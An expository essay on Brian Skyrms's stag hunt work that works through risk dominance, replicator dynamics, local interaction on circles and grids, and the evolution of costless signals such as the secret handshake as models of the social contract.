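# Brian Skyrms's The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure

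## The stag hunt as a model of the social contract

The stag hunt is a game in which each of two players can either join a risky shared venture or take a smaller reward alone. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, it is the standard model of cooperation that benefits everyone but depends on trust. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which imagines early humans hunting a deer. Each knew he had to stay at his post, but if a hare ran past he would chase it without scruple and, as quoted in the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*, would care very little that his companions had lost their prey.

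The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about the stag hunt in *The Stag Hunt*, his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in March 2001, and then in a short book, *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). He proposed making the game a focal point for social contract theory, the branch of political philosophy that treats social institutions as an agreement by which people leave a "state of nature". Many theorists in that tradition ask which agreement would be just, while Skyrms asks how people who do not cooperate could come to do so. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2007), he said that such an evolutionary analysis does not tell anyone what to do.

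### The game and its relatives

Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth or whether one man could bring down a stag alone. Skyrms assumes that a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and a lone stag hunter always fails. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
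| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game has two in which each player makes a definite choice. If your partner hunts stag, you do best to hunt stag (4 against 3), and if your partner hunts hare, you do best to hunt hare (3 against 0). The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both players a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that hunting hare is best against a partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Against such a partner, stag is worth 2 on average and hare is worth 3. A hunter should hunt stag only if he thinks the chance that the other will do so is above three quarters.

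Philosophers have paid far more attention to the prisoner's dilemma than to the stag hunt. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting is better whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, and even a player who trusted his partner completely would do better to cheat. In the stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. Skyrms illustrated the difference in the 2007 lecture with two men in a rowing boat. In the stag hunt version, they sit side by side with one oar each, and one man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each man has his own pair of oars, and both are so tired that neither wants to row whatever the other does, though both would like to be home.

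The rowboat example comes from David Hume, who used two rowers in the *Treatise of Human Nature* to show how people can act by convention without exchanging promises. Skyrms found another stag hunt in Hume's account of two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they own in common. Each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume added that a thousand people could hardly manage any such agreement.

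### The argument about the social contract

From these small cases Skyrms moved to a general claim, that the whole problem of adopting or reforming a social contract for mutual benefit has the structure of a stag hunt. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. The state of nature must be an equilibrium. If it were not, people would drift out of it unaided and there would be no problem to solve.
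2. The state in which people have adopted the contract must be an equilibrium too, since otherwise the contract would not last.
3. Everyone does better under the contract than in the state of nature.
4. Someone who works to institute the contract loses by it if the others do not join in, while someone who carries on as before runs no risk.

A game with these features is a stag hunt. Following the economist Ken Binmore, Skyrms extended the argument to reform by treating the status quo as the state of nature.

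The argument depends mostly on the requirement that the contract be an equilibrium, because this rules out the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The requirement still holds if, as a follower of Hobbes might object, contracts last because a sovereign punishes those who break them. A large enough penalty changes the payoffs so that keeping the contract is again each person's best reply to others who keep it. The objector still has to explain how people came to support the sovereign, and that looks like another stag hunt.

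The premises do not determine how hard the transition is. They also hold if a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, but then stag hunting is risk-dominant and a hunter needs only a one-in-four chance that the other will join in. The more pessimistic results below therefore depend on Skyrms's choice to make a hare worth nearly as much as a share of the stag, which the idea of a social contract does not require.

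Real contracts also involve many people, and Skyrms agreed with Hume that the problem of trust grows with the number of people. Suppose a hunt succeeds only if everybody comes, and each hunter believes that every other hunter will independently come with the same probability. At the payoffs above, joining one partner is worthwhile if that probability exceeds 75 percent. In a party of ten, it has to exceed about 97 percent, and in Hume's party of a thousand, about 99.97 percent.

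Few collective projects need everyone, however. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, which Skyrms co-authored, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008) studied groups in which some minimum number must contribute. Below the minimum, nobody gets anything. At or above it, the total contribution is multiplied by some factor and shared among all members, including those who gave nothing. In one case, three people are in a boat that needs two rowers. If the multiplier is 2.5, algebra gives two critical points for a large population that forms crews at random. When fewer than about 46 percent are willing to row, rowing dies out. When more are, the population settles at about 88 percent rowers and 12 percent passengers. Larger groups therefore still have a barrier between the two states, which Skyrms needs for his analogy. But the cooperative state now includes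 free riders, unlike that of a two-person stag hunt. Pacheco and colleagues also found that cooperation fares worse when the whole population is only slightly larger than the group.

The other difficulty is that there is usually more than one possible contract. Two hunters who agree to cooperate may still quarrel over how to divide the meat, a problem left out of the table, where each simply gets 4. In the 2007 lecture, Skyrms treated the division as a separate bargaining problem and accepted that many different contracts are possible. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, combined the two problems. His players first choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each demands a third, a half or two thirds of the catch, and they get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole.

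Bargaining on its own has two stable outcomes in this model: everyone demands half, or the population splits between people who demand a third and people who demand two thirds. Wagner computed that about 72 percent of starting points lead to the equal split. Putting the hunt first raises that percentage among populations that end up cooperating, because a hunter who expects the smaller share can hunt hare instead. Once a hare is worth more than a third of the stag, the unequal split is no longer stable. Skyrms's payoffs meet this condition, since a hare is worth 3 and a third of the stag's total value of 8 is about 2.7. Wagner also found that cooperation becomes more likely than in the plain stag hunt, but only where hares are worth little compared with the stag.

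This reply works against divisions so lopsided that the loser would rather leave. But both hunters would still do better with a split of 4.5 to 3.5 than by hunting hare, so the option of leaving gives the worse-off hunter no leverage against it. The stag hunt seems best understood as a model of whether people cooperate at all, with another game needed to model the terms of cooperation.

### Repetition turns one game into the other

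The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are more closely related than they look. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so is to his advantage. Hobbes replies that nobody who openly acts this way can expect others to admit him to their society, except by mistake. Skyrms formalizes this reply as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier and a 0.6 probability of another round after each one. The strategy Foole always defects. The strategy Trigger cooperates until the partner defects, and always defects after that.

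Such a pair plays an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds. Two Triggers each earn 2 a round, or 5 in total, and two Fooles each earn 1 a round, or 2.5 in total. When a Trigger meets a Foole, the Trigger gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the expected 1.5 later rounds, for a total of 1.5. The Foole gets 3 in the first round and the same 1.5 afterward, for a total of 4.5.

| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner plays Foole |
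|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Foole** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

This is a stag hunt in the wider sense Skyrms allows, where the safe option may have a somewhat higher payoff when the partner cooperates. Trigger and Foole are each the best reply to themselves.

How much repetition does this take? Write *w* for the probability of another round. Two Triggers earn 2/(1 − *w*) each, and a Foole facing a Trigger earns 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The former is larger only when *w* is above one half, and below that value, as Skyrms remarked in a note to the address, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. For Trigger to be risk-dominant it must also do better against a partner who is equally likely to be either type, and this requires 2 + *w* > 4 − 2*w*, so *w* has to exceed two thirds. Skyrms's 0.6 falls between the two values. Against an even chance of either partner Trigger averages 3.25 and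 Foole 3.5, so cooperation has become possible but remains the riskier choice. (The address used different numbers, with every payoff in the single round higher by 1, which leaves both thresholds where they are.)

Hobbes's argument therefore persuades a Foole only if he believes that the people around him are not Fooles. Skyrms drew a mischievous corollary about John Rawls, who recommended that people choose the social contract whose worst outcome is best. Trigger's worst outcome is 1.5 and Foole's is 2.5, so someone following Rawls's rule would choose to be Hobbes's Foole. John Maynard Smith's haystack model, a biological account of selection between groups, converts the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in much the same way. In both cases, the problem of cooperation remains, but in a different form.

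The calculation includes only two strategies, which makes Trigger look slightly better than it is. In a population of Triggers, someone who cooperates unconditionally does exactly as well as a Trigger, so the payoffs don't prevent unconditional cooperators from becoming common. A Foole who arrived after that would prosper.

### Why hare hunters go on hunting hare

Both states are equilibria, and the theory of rational choice does little to explain how a population gets from the worse one to the better. The theory covers what a hunter should do given his beliefs about the others, but the hunters have to change those beliefs to leave the hare equilibrium, and the theory does not explain why they would. Skyrms turned instead to Hume's idea that conventions arise gradually, and to a standard model of gradual change called the replicator dynamics. It describes a large population in which strategies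 that earn more than the average spread and those that earn less become less common, through reproduction or imitation.

Let *x* be the share of stag hunters, and suppose that hunters meet at random. A stag hunter then earns 4*x* on average and a hare hunter always earns 3. The replicator dynamics gives

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*x* − 3),

which is positive when *x* is above 0.75 and negative when it is below. At 80 percent stag hunters earn 3.2 and gain ground. At 70 percent they earn 2.8 and lose it, until only hare hunters remain. The set of starting populations that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction, so the hare basin here takes up three quarters of the possible starting points and the stag basin one quarter. A few pioneers in a population of hare hunters earn next to nothing and disappear. Skyrms pointed out that the same holds for any deterministic process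 in which above-average strategies grow and below-average ones decline, so the fault does not lie in some peculiarity of the replicator equation.

A population might cross the threshold by chance, if enough people happen to try stag hunting at once, whether by mistake or as an experiment. But it can cross back the same way. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, worked out where a population spends its time when such errors are very rare but never stop. In games of this type, it is almost always at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

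Suppose that twenty hunters play repeatedly. In each round, every hunter chooses the best response to what the other nineteen did in the previous round, but has a one in a hundred chance of picking the wrong action instead. If all are hunting stag, five simultaneous errors are enough to switch the group to hare, and the chance of at least five in a given round is a little over one in a million. If all are hunting hare, it takes sixteen errors to switch the group to stag, and the chance of that is about 5 in 10²⁹. So the social contract rarely breaks down, but when everyone is hunting hare, it practically never forms. Skyrms commented that so far he seemed to have shown only how a social contract might spontaneously dissolve into the state of nature.

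One reason not to take this result at face value is the waiting time. The twenty stag hunters in the example would typically cooperate for about 700,000 rounds before an accident ended their cooperation, which is too long to matter much to any actual society. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Glenn Ellison made the general point in 1993 that errors can take an extremely long time to move a population from one equilibrium to the other.

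The other reason concerns the errors. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, asked why people should experiment as often when they already earn the game's highest payoff as when they are stuck with less. Their example is a stag hunt that pays each player 8 at the better equilibrium and 6 at the safer one, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the partner gets 4. With equal error rates, the population ends up at the safer equilibrium. If the error rate is instead ε in the basin of the safer equilibrium and ε^*a* in the basin of the better one, the prediction for a large population reverses once *a* exceeds 3/2.

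The same reasoning applied to Skyrms's payoffs gives a critical exponent of 3. If hare hunters experiment once in a hundred times, stag hunters must do so less than once in a million. This condition is demanding, and halving the error rate among stag hunters would not change the long-run result. Still, Bergin and Lipman proved that suitable error rates can support any long-run prediction of the error-free process, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on an assumption about how people experiment that its proponents had not defended. Skyrms did state his assumption that errors are small and independent across individuals.

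### What people do in the laboratory

People have hunted together since the beginning of the species, and they cooperate in experiments more readily than the long-run theory suggests. Skyrms reports that stag hunting was the most frequent first-round choice in a series of experiments. When the experimenters kept pairing the members of a group at random, some groups converged on stag and others on hare, and the basin of attraction in which a group started nearly always determined the outcome.

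That pattern fits the replicator model well and undercuts the idea that people arrive with a habit of playing safe. It gives only limited support for optimism, since at payoffs of 4, 0 and 3 a group with 60 percent stag hunters in the first round still moves toward hunting hare. The role of the starting point is also less certain than it looks. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli, writing on stag hunts with many players, pointed out that a group of risk-averse people would choose hare in the first round and in every later one. An observer might conclude that early choices had trapped the group, when its members were choosing hare each time because they were risk-averse.

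The address twice cites van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, as experimental evidence, once to show that cooperation is harder in large groups and once to show that people will hunt stag despite the risk. The subjects played repeatedly and could not talk to each other. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, traced their behaviour to uncertainty about what the other players would do, and argued that a model of gradual adaptation explains it better than the usual refinements of equilibrium theory. This supports Skyrms's choice of method. But the experiment tests his game only indirectly because, as Al-Ubaydli notes, it used a "weakest link" game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution in the group.

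Economists have since disagreed about how often coordination fails. In a 2003 review of the research, Colin Camerer listed the frequency of failure among the basic conclusions, but later reviewers of the experiments judged failure more likely to be the exception. There is more agreement that players respond strongly to how risky the payoffs are when everything else stays the same, much as the 75 percent threshold suggests.

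The experiment that impressed Skyrms most was by Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio (2000). They gave subjects a series of stag hunts in which both the payoffs and the labels on the actions changed from game to game. Subjects couldn't get into the habit of pressing a particular button, so they had to find a rule that carried over between games. The subjects converged on the payoff-dominant action, although nothing identified it to them as "stag".

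Skyrms's problem arises in a group with an established practice of hunting hare, and none of these groups began with one. The experiments show that strangers with no shared history can often find the better equilibrium, but they leave open how a society already settled in the worse one could get out. Skyrms concluded that the theory needed to be richer, and he reexamined the assumption, shared by all the calculations above, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

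## Correlation and playing with neighbours

When players meet at random, a lone stag hunter in a large population of hare hunters almost never finds a partner. A few stag hunters who mostly hunted with each other would each earn close to 4, which is more than any hare hunter gets. Skyrms therefore looks for anything that could produce correlation, meaning that players meet their own type more often than they would under random pairing.

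To put a number on it, suppose that with probability *e* you meet someone of your own type, and that otherwise you meet a random member of the population, a share *p* of whom hunt stag. A stag hunter then finds a stag-hunting partner with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and a hare hunter with probability (1 − *e*)*p*. The difference between the two is *e*, and Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, measures correlation by this same difference. At payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, stag pays more than hare when

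*e* + (1 − *e*)*p* > 0.75.

Without correlation, this is the 75 percent threshold. With correlation, *e* has to exceed 0.5 if half the population hunts stag and 0.75 if almost nobody does, so in the second case the few stag hunters must hunt with each other more than three times in four.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also needs correlation, and the correlation has to be permanent. Under a rule from the biologist William Hamilton, cooperation spreads when the correlation times the benefit to the partner exceeds the cost to the cooperator. In the dilemma described earlier, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so *e* has to stay above one half however many people cooperate. In the stag hunt, the correlation needed falls as the share of stag hunters grows, and none is needed once that share passes 75 percent. Skyrms pointed out in the 2007 lecture that cooperation can then survive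 even if the correlation fades.

### Mice in haystacks

John Maynard Smith's haystack model (1964) shows how group life can produce correlation without anyone choosing a partner. In Skyrms's simplified version, two mice picked at random settle in each haystack in autumn. Over the winter they play the prisoner's dilemma, and each mouse leaves as many offspring as its payoff. In spring the farmer takes the haystacks down and the mice mix again.

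Two defectors leave one offspring each, so their haystack always holds two mice. When a defector settles with a cooperator, the cooperator leaves no offspring and the defector leaves three, who then only replace themselves. Two cooperators leave four offspring between them, and those four leave eight. After the first round of breeding, every mouse shares its haystack only with its own type, so the correlation is perfect.

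If the haystacks stand for only one round of breeding, the payoffs are those of the dilemma and defection wins. If they stand for two, the number of descendants each founder leaves is as follows:

| | Other founder cooperates | Other founder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

The economist Ted Bergstrom suggested viewing the model as a game between founders, and that game is a stag hunt. If a share *p* of the mice cooperate in autumn, a cooperating founder leaves 4*p* descendants on average and a defecting founder leaves 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperators increase their share when *p* is above one half, and defection takes over from any start below that. At exactly one half, both types leave two descendants on average and the mixture stays the same, so Skyrms is slightly off when he writes that defection will take over if the population starts out equally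 divided.

A third round of breeding raises the top payoff from 4 to 8 and lowers the threshold to one sixth. With *n* rounds, the threshold is 1/(2^*n* − 2), or about one in a thousand after ten rounds. By then, however, a haystack founded by two cooperators would hold 2,048 mice, and the model doesn't limit their food. The threshold also never reaches zero. When cooperators are very rare, nearly all of them settle with a defector and leave no descendants, so there are hardly any cooperative haystacks.

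### Best responses on a circle and a star

The most obvious source of correlation among people is that they deal mainly with those who live nearby. In 1993 Ellison studied this case with players on a circle. Each plays with one neighbour on either side and, apart from occasional errors, chooses the best response to what those two last did. A hunter with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour would earn 4 + 0 = 4 from stag and 3 + 3 = 6 from hare, so he chooses hare. He hunts stag only if both neighbours do. Two hare hunters side by side therefore both stay with hare, and each converts the neighbour on his other side. The patch grows by two hunters every round until it fills the circle, while a patch of stag hunters shrinks at the same rate.

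The long waiting times that made the earlier pessimistic result look harmless therefore no longer apply. If the twenty stag hunters of that example stood in a circle, two adjacent errors would be enough to end their cooperation. Such a pair occurs about once in 500 rounds, so cooperation would no longer last for hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, the book's third chapter, Skyrms (2003) calls hare hunting "contagious". In the address he added that Peyton Young had found the same result on many structures other than the circle.

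Skyrms presented one exception in the address as a fable. A central figure, the Huntsman, hunts in turn with every other member of the group, and the others hunt only with him. Everyone chooses best responses and sometimes makes an error, but the Huntsman revises his choice much less often than the rest. If everyone is hunting hare and he happens to switch to stag, the others follow, because their only partner now hunts stag. They also follow if he switches from stag to hare. Errors by the others hardly matter, because they correct them before he reacts. Since the Huntsman is equally likely to err in either direction, the group hunts stag about half the time.

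Skyrms adapted the fable from a four-player example in Jackson and Watts's *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (2001), where the central player has no special patience. At Skyrms's payoffs, if one of the central player's three partners switches to hare, stag is worth 8 to him and hare 9, so he does better to switch too. Any of the four players can therefore end the stag hunt with a single error, but only the central player can start it with one. The group hunts stag less than half the time, but that share does not shrink to zero as errors become rarer.

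This more hopeful result relies on the assumption that players make errors that lose them a lot as often as errors that lose them little. When everyone hunts stag, a Huntsman who tries hare loses 1 per partner. When everyone hunts hare, he loses 3 per partner by trying stag. Young had concluded that the risk-dominant convention prevails in the long run on any fixed network, and Jackson and Watts traced the disagreement to his assumption that errors depend on payoffs. The Huntsman can lead the group out of hare hunting only if he is about as willing to experiment when he stands to lose more.

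### Copying the most successful neighbour

Work on a different game had given Skyrms reason to expect playing with neighbours to make more difference. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, which shares its title with the book's second chapter, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player bargained over ten dimes with each of the eight players around him, in a game like Wagner's. After each round, every player copied his most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than he had. In more than 99.5 percent of runs from random starts, everyone came to demand half, after about 16 rounds on average. The replicator dynamics led to the equal split from only about 62 percent of starts. To find out whether imitation alone explained the difference, Alexander and Skyrms gave each player eight new random partners every round. Everyone then came to demand half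 in only about 68 percent of runs.

The equal split spreads because players at the border who demand five dimes earn 35, while the players opposite who demand six can earn at most 30.

Skyrms then ran the stag hunt on the same kind of grid with the same imitation rule. Zollman, in *Talking to Neighbors*, reports that stag hunting took over in 99 percent of the starting populations Skyrms sampled. Zollman does not say how much a hare was worth in those runs, which matters a great deal, because at the standard payoffs a straight front between stag hunters and hare hunters does not move. A stag hunter in the first rank has five stag-hunting neighbours and earns 20, while every hare hunter earns 24. The stag hunter keeps hunting stag because he sees a stag hunter in the rank behind him earning 32, and the hare hunter facing him keeps hunting hare because none of his neighbours earns more than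 he does.

At these payoffs, a hare hunter switches only if he is next to a stag hunter with at least seven stag-hunting neighbours. This happens at the corners of a patch of hare hunters surrounded by stag hunters, so such patches wear away. A square of nine stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters survives but does not grow. Zollman calculated that the square grows only if a hare is worth less than five eighths of a share of the stag, and in Skyrms's table a hare is worth three quarters of a share.

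The starting mix therefore also matters. If half of the 10,000 players hunt stag and their positions are random, about 175 stag hunters will have the seven stag-hunting neighbours they need. If only one in ten hunts stag, the chance that any stag hunter has seven such neighbours is below one in a thousand, and stag hunting almost certainly dies out. A success rate of 99 percent cannot hold at these payoffs for populations that start with so few stag hunters, though it is more plausible for those that start with a more even mix. In Zollman's simulations, where players could also exchange signals, the average share hunting stag stayed at 96 percent or more until a hare was worth seven eighths of a share of the stag.

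A random mixture is a much easier starting point than the state of nature, where everyone hunts hare. At payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, stag hunting gains a lasting foothold in an all-hare population only if at least eight of the nine hunters in some three-by-three square try stag at the same moment. If hunters make errors one time in a hundred, the chance of this happening anywhere on the grid in a given round is about eight in a trillion. The grid therefore does little to explain how cooperation begins, but it makes it much easier for cooperation to spread once it has a foothold. If two adjacent hare hunters on the border both try stag, a stag hunter behind them has seven stag-hunting neighbours, and the rest of the hare hunters in that row switch to stag one by one.

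### How much depends on the rule

The grid also doesn't explain why stag hunters survive. Lee and Valentinyi (2000), whose work Zollman describes, let players on a large grid choose best responses to their four nearest neighbours, and hare hunting took over even without errors. Skyrms made the reverse comparison by putting imitators on Ellison's circle. In a block of three or more stag hunters, those inside earn 8 and those at the ends earn 4, while every hare hunter earns 6. The stag hunters at the ends copy the ones inside, and the neighbouring hare hunters don't switch because they earn more than the stag hunters next to them, so neither group spreads.

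Players may also observe people further away than those they hunt with. If each can observe everyone within two steps, the hare hunter next to the block sees a stag hunter earning 8 and switches to stag. The table shows what happens at the standard payoffs to a block of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters, where the block is at least three long on the circle or three by three on the grid.

| | Best response | Copy the best adjacent player | Copy the best player within two steps |
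|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle, two neighbours** | Shrinks | Stays the same | Grows |
| **Grid, eight neighbours** | Shrinks | Stays the same | Grows |

In these cases the revision rule determines the outcome, and the shape of the neighbourhood makes no difference. The rule also matters in games other than the stag hunt. According to the textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, a large 2009 simulation study by Roca and colleagues found that the decision rule can play a major role in how spatial structure affects two-player games.

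Zollman thinks best response is too complicated for bacteria and too simple for people, who can consider the future and treat different partners differently. But imitation is also odd when the players are people, because it can protect cooperation when the imitator overlooks how his circumstances differ from his neighbour's. The stag hunter on the border of the grid earns 20 and would earn 24 by switching to hare. Instead he copies the man behind him, who earns 32 largely because he is surrounded by stag hunters. A hunter who noticed this difference would switch to hare. The biological reading avoids this difficulty, because if success means having more offspring, and the offspring settle nearby, nobody has to infer anything from what a neighbour earns.

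In the 2007 lecture, Skyrms called the wider view the crucial modification. He credited Eshel, Sansone and Shaked with the idea of separating the neighbourhood in which players interact from the one they learn from or send offspring to. A plant, for instance, competes with the plants beside it but may scatter its seeds widely. If the second neighbourhood is sufficiently larger than the first, a small cluster of stag hunters can take over the whole population, although the cluster still has to form.

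Local interaction can also help behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. One strain of *E. coli* makes a poison that kills other strains, but making it reduces the strain's own reproduction. A few poisoners in a well-stirred beaker do little damage to the other bacteria, which outbreed them, but a clump of poisoners in a petri dish can take over. Skyrms reports that evolution reliably favours this kind of spite when individuals interact over a large area and imitate or reproduce over a small one.

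## Costless signals before the hunt

Haystacks and neighbourhoods help stag hunters by changing whom they meet. Hunters who meet at random could do as well if they knew what each partner would do, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and they bind no one.

Skyrms began *Cheap Talk* (2003), the book's fifth chapter, with reasons to doubt that costless signals work. The economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi had suggested that a reliable signal may have to be too costly to fake when some individuals gain by deceiving others. An antelope that leaps high in view of a wolf shows that it is fast, but a hunter who says he will hunt stag doesn't prove that he will.

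### A promise that anyone would make

The game theorist Robert Aumann made a more specific objection in 1990, which depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, a hare hunter earns 3 whatever his partner does, so he has no reason to lie. Aumann's argument applies only if a hare hunter does better when his partner hunts stag, perhaps because he then has no competition for the hare, as Skyrms suggested in the address.

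Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, use an example of this kind. Two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each, while a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 8 and leaves the partner with 0. A hunter wants his partner to hunt stag whatever he intends to hunt himself, because it raises his payoff from 0 to 9 if he hunts stag and from 7 to 8 if he hunts hare. He will therefore promise to hunt stag in either case, so his partner can't learn from the promise what he intends to do.

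The economist Joseph Farrell had argued that the promise could still work because it is self-committing. If the listener believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does best to keep his word, since he gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. Aumann argued that the promise is not self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to believe it even when he means to break it. According to *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), Farrell found this argument compelling when players choose their action before their message, but thought the matter much less clear when they choose the action afterward. In 1996 Farrell and Matthew Rabin again acknowledged the argument's force but said they still suspected that talk would do a good deal to get the players to hunt stag.

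Ellingsen and Östling tried to explain why costless messages might lead players to hunt stag. In their model, the most naive player picks an action at random and announces it truthfully. A player who expects to meet such people believes what he hears. A player who reasons one step further expects to be believed, so he promises to hunt stag and then does it. Without messages, every player who reasons at all hunts hare. But the explanation assumes that people prefer to tell the truth when lying gains them nothing, and without that assumption talk makes no difference in the model.

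Rational choice theory doesn't settle whether talk will help, even when nobody gains by lying. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that there is always an equilibrium in which messages convey nothing and listeners ignore them. The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria compare payoffs, and costless messages have no direct effect on payoffs.

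### Signals that start without a meaning

These arguments assume that the word "stag" already means stag. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms (2002) dropped that assumption and let signal use evolve along with hunting behavior.

The book's fourth chapter is about how signals could acquire meaning. The philosopher David Lewis had described a game in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends an arbitrary signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both earn a payoff if the act fits the state. Zollman reports that under the replicator dynamics most starting populations come to use the signals consistently, without prior agreement. In Lewis's game, however, both players want the information to get through.

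In Skyrms's model of the stag hunt, each player sends one of two signals, A or B, sees the partner's signal, and then chooses an action. A strategy specifies which signal to send, what to do on receiving A, and what to do on receiving B, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. Zollman named four types of strategy, each with one version that sends A and another that sends B.

| Type | Partner sends the same signal | Partner sends the other signal |
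|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunter** | Stag | Stag |
| **Nationalist** | Stag | Hare |
| **Individualist** | Hare | Stag |
| **Hare Hunter** | Hare | Hare |

### The secret handshake

Suppose everyone sends A and hunts hare, and then a few Nationalists appear who send B. When a Nationalist meets a native, the Nationalist sees A and hunts hare, so both earn 3. When two Nationalists meet, each sees B and they hunt stag together for 4. Nationalists therefore earn 3 + *m* on average, where *m* is their share of the population, while natives earn 3.

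Nationalists therefore have an advantage however rare they are, whereas stag hunters who can't recognize each other need 75 percent of the population to have one. The hare equilibrium is no longer stable against newcomers with an unused signal. The economist Arthur Robson described this mechanism in 1990, and it became known as the secret handshake. Nationalists spread slowly at first because their advantage is tiny while they rarely meet each other. In the replicator equation, they take about eighteen times as long to grow from 1 percent of the population to half as from half to 99 percent.

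Aumann's payoffs don't prevent this. In Ellingsen and Östling's example, Nationalists and natives earn 7 from each other, and two Nationalists earn 9. Impostors, who also send B but always hunt hare, could stop the Nationalists. At payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, Nationalists spread only if they outnumber impostors by more than three to one. The 75 percent threshold still applies, but only among the people who send B. If many natives already send B, a small group of Nationalists will keep hunting stag with partners who hunt hare.

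Once the Nationalists have taken over, an impostor does worse than they do, earning 3 to their 4. In the prisoner's dilemma an impostor does better, because a defector who gives the right signal earns more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025) gave players of the dilemma eight strategies of the same form, with silence as one of the two signals. When players met at random and selection was strong, defectors took over. When players were arranged on a grid, cooperation could survive, but only while the cost of cooperating was below about 0.3 of the net gain from mutual cooperation, and in Skyrms's version of the dilemma the two are equal.

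A population of hare hunters that uses both signals can also become vulnerable over time. Hare hunters earn 3 whichever signal they send, so nothing keeps both in use, and if one disappears by chance, the handshake becomes possible again. Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, analyzed a process that allows this kind of drift and proved that only the efficient outcome is stable when the players' interests do not conflict. More signals should also make it easier to find an unused one. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, also stressed the importance of having many messages, though for games in which both players always receive the same payoff.

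### Where random populations end up

Skyrms also followed the replicator dynamics from 10,000 randomly chosen mixtures of the eight strategies. He used payoffs to which Aumann's argument applies: 15 each for two stag hunters, 7 each for two hare hunters, and 8 for a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter, who gets 0. Zollman reports that everyone ended up hunting stag in 75 percent of cases and hunting hare in 13 percent, while in 11 percent the population reached a new mixed equilibrium.

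These figures are not comparable with the one-quarter basin described earlier, because the payoffs are different. With payoffs of 15, 0, 8 and 7, stag hunting spreads without signals whenever more than half the population hunts stag, so about half of the random starts would end in stag hunting. Signals raise that share to three quarters and reduce the share that ends in universal hare hunting from one half to about an eighth. According to Zollman, Skyrms obtained similar results with several other payoffs.

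On average, half of the responses to signals in a random mixture are already to hunt stag. So, as on the grid, we can learn little from success from such starts about how a population of only hare hunters could change. The handshake matters more for explaining that change.

The new equilibrium consists of Individualists, half of whom send A and half B. Each hunts stag with those who send the other signal and hare with those who send his own. An Individualist earns 15 in half of his meetings and 7 in the rest, an average of 11. If A-senders become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less, which restores the balance. Against this population, an unconditional Stag Hunter or Hare Hunter earns only 7.5 and a Nationalist 4, so none of them can invade. Zollman found this the most counterintuitive result, since groups that cooperate only with outsiders are rare.

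Among Individualists, a player who knows his own signal and sees his partner's can predict exactly what the partner will do. When everyone in a population hunts stag, he can predict this without seeing the signal. Signals can still have led the population to that state, through what Skyrms calls transient information.

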